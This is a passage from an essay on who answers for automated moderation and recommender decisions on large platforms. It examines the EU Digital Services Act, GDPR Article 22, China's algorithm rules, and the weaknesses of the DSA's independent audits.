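Software can also be more consistent. A fixed version of a checker can give the same post the same verdict every time, while two reviewers may disagree about it. But consistency isn't always fair. If a platform's only checker misreads a dialect, the mistake affects everyone who writes in that dialect, not just the people in one reviewer's queue.

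Appeals to a human reviewer are still useful when users can supply new facts, but the case for them is weaker when the facts are clear and the software has been shown to apply the rule better than people do. A platform could give a quick automated answer first and offer human review on request, at least when someone's account or income is at stake. It would still be responsible for the error rates of both.

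### Putting the responsibility on the company

A platform could automate most decisions about individual posts and still be accountable if the company and its executives answered for the results. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) partly works this way. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in February 2026 that the act makes platforms responsible for their effects on users (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

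The possible penalties are large. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion. Actual fines have been much smaller. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, two years after opening its investigation. It has also fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

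A company can be fined without anyone identifying the person who could have decided differently. Article 41 of the DSA partly addresses this by requiring very large platforms to appoint an independent head of compliance who reports directly to management. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, prosecutors can charge a named senior manager if a company fails to give Ofcom information it has demanded, but the manager is then answerable for withholding information, not for what the recommender did.

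Naming the wrong executive could also make someone a scapegoat for decisions they don't control. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), auditors mostly approved of platforms' compliance departments in 2025, but some found missing approvals from the head of compliance or too little evidence of the department's authority. A head of compliance who can't stop a launch has little control over the recommender, so the executive who approves changes to it would be a better choice.

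Nobody can review billions of ranking choices a day, so holding the company responsible is the only realistic option for ordinary ranking. This is less satisfactory for someone who has lost an account or a livelihood, because a fine several years later won't restore either. A platform could therefore reserve human decisions for cases with serious consequences or disputed facts, as long as its executives answered for everything else.

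### What the law requires

European law already combines human decisions in some individual cases with company responsibility for the whole system:

| Law | Main requirement | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | No solely automated decisions on complaints | Qualified staff |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions with serious effects | A person, if the user asks, in some cases |
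| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to society | The company |
| DSA, Article 37 | Annual independent audit | An outside auditor, then the company |
| DSA, Article 40 | Access to data | The company, for regulators and approved researchers |

The last three rows apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of platforms and ChatGPT to the list of search engines.

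Under Article 20, users can complain when a platform removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account for breaking the rules. They can also complain if the platform takes no action on something they reported as illegal. Software may make the first decision, but the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The article doesn't specify how much time staff must spend on a case or how often they should disagree with the software.

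The right to human involvement also doesn't help with harmful patterns, because it covers checks on individual items. A teenager whose feed contains 300 lawful dieting videos has no restricted post to complain about. Articles 34 and 35 require the company to deal with the pattern.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

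Most ranking decisions probably don't have such serious effects, but some restrictions do. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X's automated restriction of Danny Mekić's account, which he used professionally. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, adding a moderator who almost always follows the checker's score might not exempt a platform from Article 22.

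In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would let a company use an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make automation easier to justify, but the proposal kept the right to ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

*Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes the subject of Articles 34 and 35 as risks from how services are built and used. Companies must assess these risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) explains that the assessment must cover recommenders, moderation, adverts and the use of data. Companies must then take reasonable, proportionate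 and effective measures against these risks, but the law sets no numerical limits on harm.

Article 40 should make these assessments easier to check. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works, and approved researchers can request data to study risks to society. The detailed rules for researchers took effect on 29 October 2025. KPMG found that researchers had made no requests in the period the 2025 audits covered, so a positive opinion could show only that a platform had procedures ready.

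With this access, auditors could answer questions they can't answer with test accounts, such as how many teenagers have a feed full of sad videos. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) conclude in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that outsiders can run useful audits without a platform's help, but that its support can make the findings more precise and help auditors identify causes better.

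China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, place the main responsibility on the company and give the state much more influence over content. Companies must regularly review their algorithms, may not use models that encourage addiction, and must let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the internet regulator.

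The Chinese rules also require companies to set up ways for people to intervene manually, and to promote information that reflects "mainstream values" prominently, such as on home pages and lists of popular searches. Human control here partly serves the government's preferences. An accountable system needs both a standard set by someone with authority and an opportunity for users to challenge it. The Chinese system has such a standard but gives users little opportunity to challenge it.

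### What the DSA audits have found

The annual audits under Article 37 should show whether very large platforms meet their duties. KPMG, which audits TikTok, compared the 23 reports published in late 2025. Auditors gave 19 services a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of their opinions on individual obligations were negative. Failing one obligation is usually enough for a negative overall opinion.

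These are the results for the obligations that matter most here:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in complaints, Article 20(6) | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Explaining the recommender, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Choice of recommender, Article 27(3) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| A feed without profiling, Article 38 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
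| Assessing risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

A year earlier, 13–25% of the opinions on the recommender obligations in Articles 27 and 38 had been negative. But these obligations mainly concern explanations and choices. A platform could explain its recommender clearly, offer a feed without profiling and still fill a teenager's default feed with sad videos. Articles 34 and 35, on assessing and reducing risks, cover that harm, and fewer than a third of the opinions on them were fully positive.

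The evidence behind a positive opinion can also be weak. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors had tested recommender controls in the first round of audits, published in late 2024. YouTube's auditors compared its recommendations before and after changing the settings, but didn't report how large the difference was. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram reported mainly that the options existed and were easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether the controls had worked throughout the audit period.

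Solarova and colleagues found that the auditors who acknowledged such limits reached negative conclusions, while other audits reached positive conclusions based on unsupported claims. They recommend test accounts. For instance, an auditor could give two accounts different viewing histories and switch both to the feed without profiling. If their feeds differ more than those of two identical accounts, the platform may still be using the viewing histories.

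Most auditors in the first round explicitly declined to judge the algorithms. In its YouTube report, quoted in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), Ernst & Young said it gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in reports on other platforms. A reader who sees only that YouTube passed the audit of an obligation could easily assume that the auditor had tested much more than it did.

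Auditors also left out many duties that the Commission was already investigating, saying the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. KPMG therefore gave no opinion in 2024 on how TikTok assessed and reduced its main risks, where an independent opinion would have been most useful. Martin reports that when the Commission reached its preliminary finding against the For You feed two years later, it said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems.

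### Who chooses the auditor and the standard

Platforms choose and pay their auditors. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes some of the DSA's protections against conflicts of interest. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. These rules don't stop a platform from replacing an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes.

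In X's first audit, FTI Consulting found gaps in how X assessed the effects of its recommender, and criticised X for treating demotion only as a way to reduce risk. Demotion could also create risks by leaving more borderline posts online, even if fewer people saw them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

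The DSA allows a platform to change auditors, and X's switch doesn't prove that it wanted an easier audit, but it does affect the statistics. KPMG found no negative opinions on individual obligations in X's second report, but part of that apparent improvement came from an auditor declining to answer. Ernst & Young, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so a platform that wants a different approach has few large firms to choose from.

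Platforms also help set the standards they are audited against. When a legal term is unclear, auditors often use the company's own definition. Zornetta, quoting an earlier critic, compares this to giving auditors an "answer key" for grading the company's homework. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that platforms interpreted the rule that a choice of recommender must be "easily accessible" differently. Pinterest specified one click from an initial pop-up, while Snap's definition was "available to all users". Two platforms could therefore pass an audit of the same obligation by meeting different standards.

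The auditing firms aren't solely to blame, since several had warned the Commission that leaving the criteria to auditors would make reports harder to compare and could weaken the auditors' independence. The reports have revealed some useful details. Holznagel learned from one that Facebook considers 72 hours a timely response to a complaint, and that it temporarily blocks users for frequent illegal posts only after seven violations in a year. Regulators and users can now argue about whether those limits are reasonable.

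Audits can also give false assurance, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* shows that an honest auditor isn't enough to prevent it. In 2020, auditors hired by Facebook called its approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal", but Facebook promised only to adopt more of their proposals. The DSA is somewhat stricter because it gives a platform a month to explain how it will respond to a critical audit. X's response shows that a platform can still refuse and leave the Commission to decide whether to act.

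Even an honest audit with a clear standard can miss a harm if the law defines it too narrowly. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok test accounts for ten days. Each pair had one minor and one adult with the same interests. The DSA bans targeting minors with adverts, and TikTok appeared to comply for the adverts it sold. But it matched influencers' promotions to the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as it matched ordinary adverts to the adults' interests. The ban doesn't cover these promotions because the advertiser doesn't pay TikTok to show them. A platform could therefore pass an audit of the ban while continuing the practice, though three pairs of accounts are too few to measure the problem precisely.

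Regulators could make the audits more independent without making taxpayers fund them. Very large platforms already pay the Commission an annual fee for supervision, and a similar fee could pay for auditors that the Commission selects. These auditors would use published definitions and run tests with accounts the platform doesn't know about. The platform could then no longer choose who examines its recommender or what counts as a pass.
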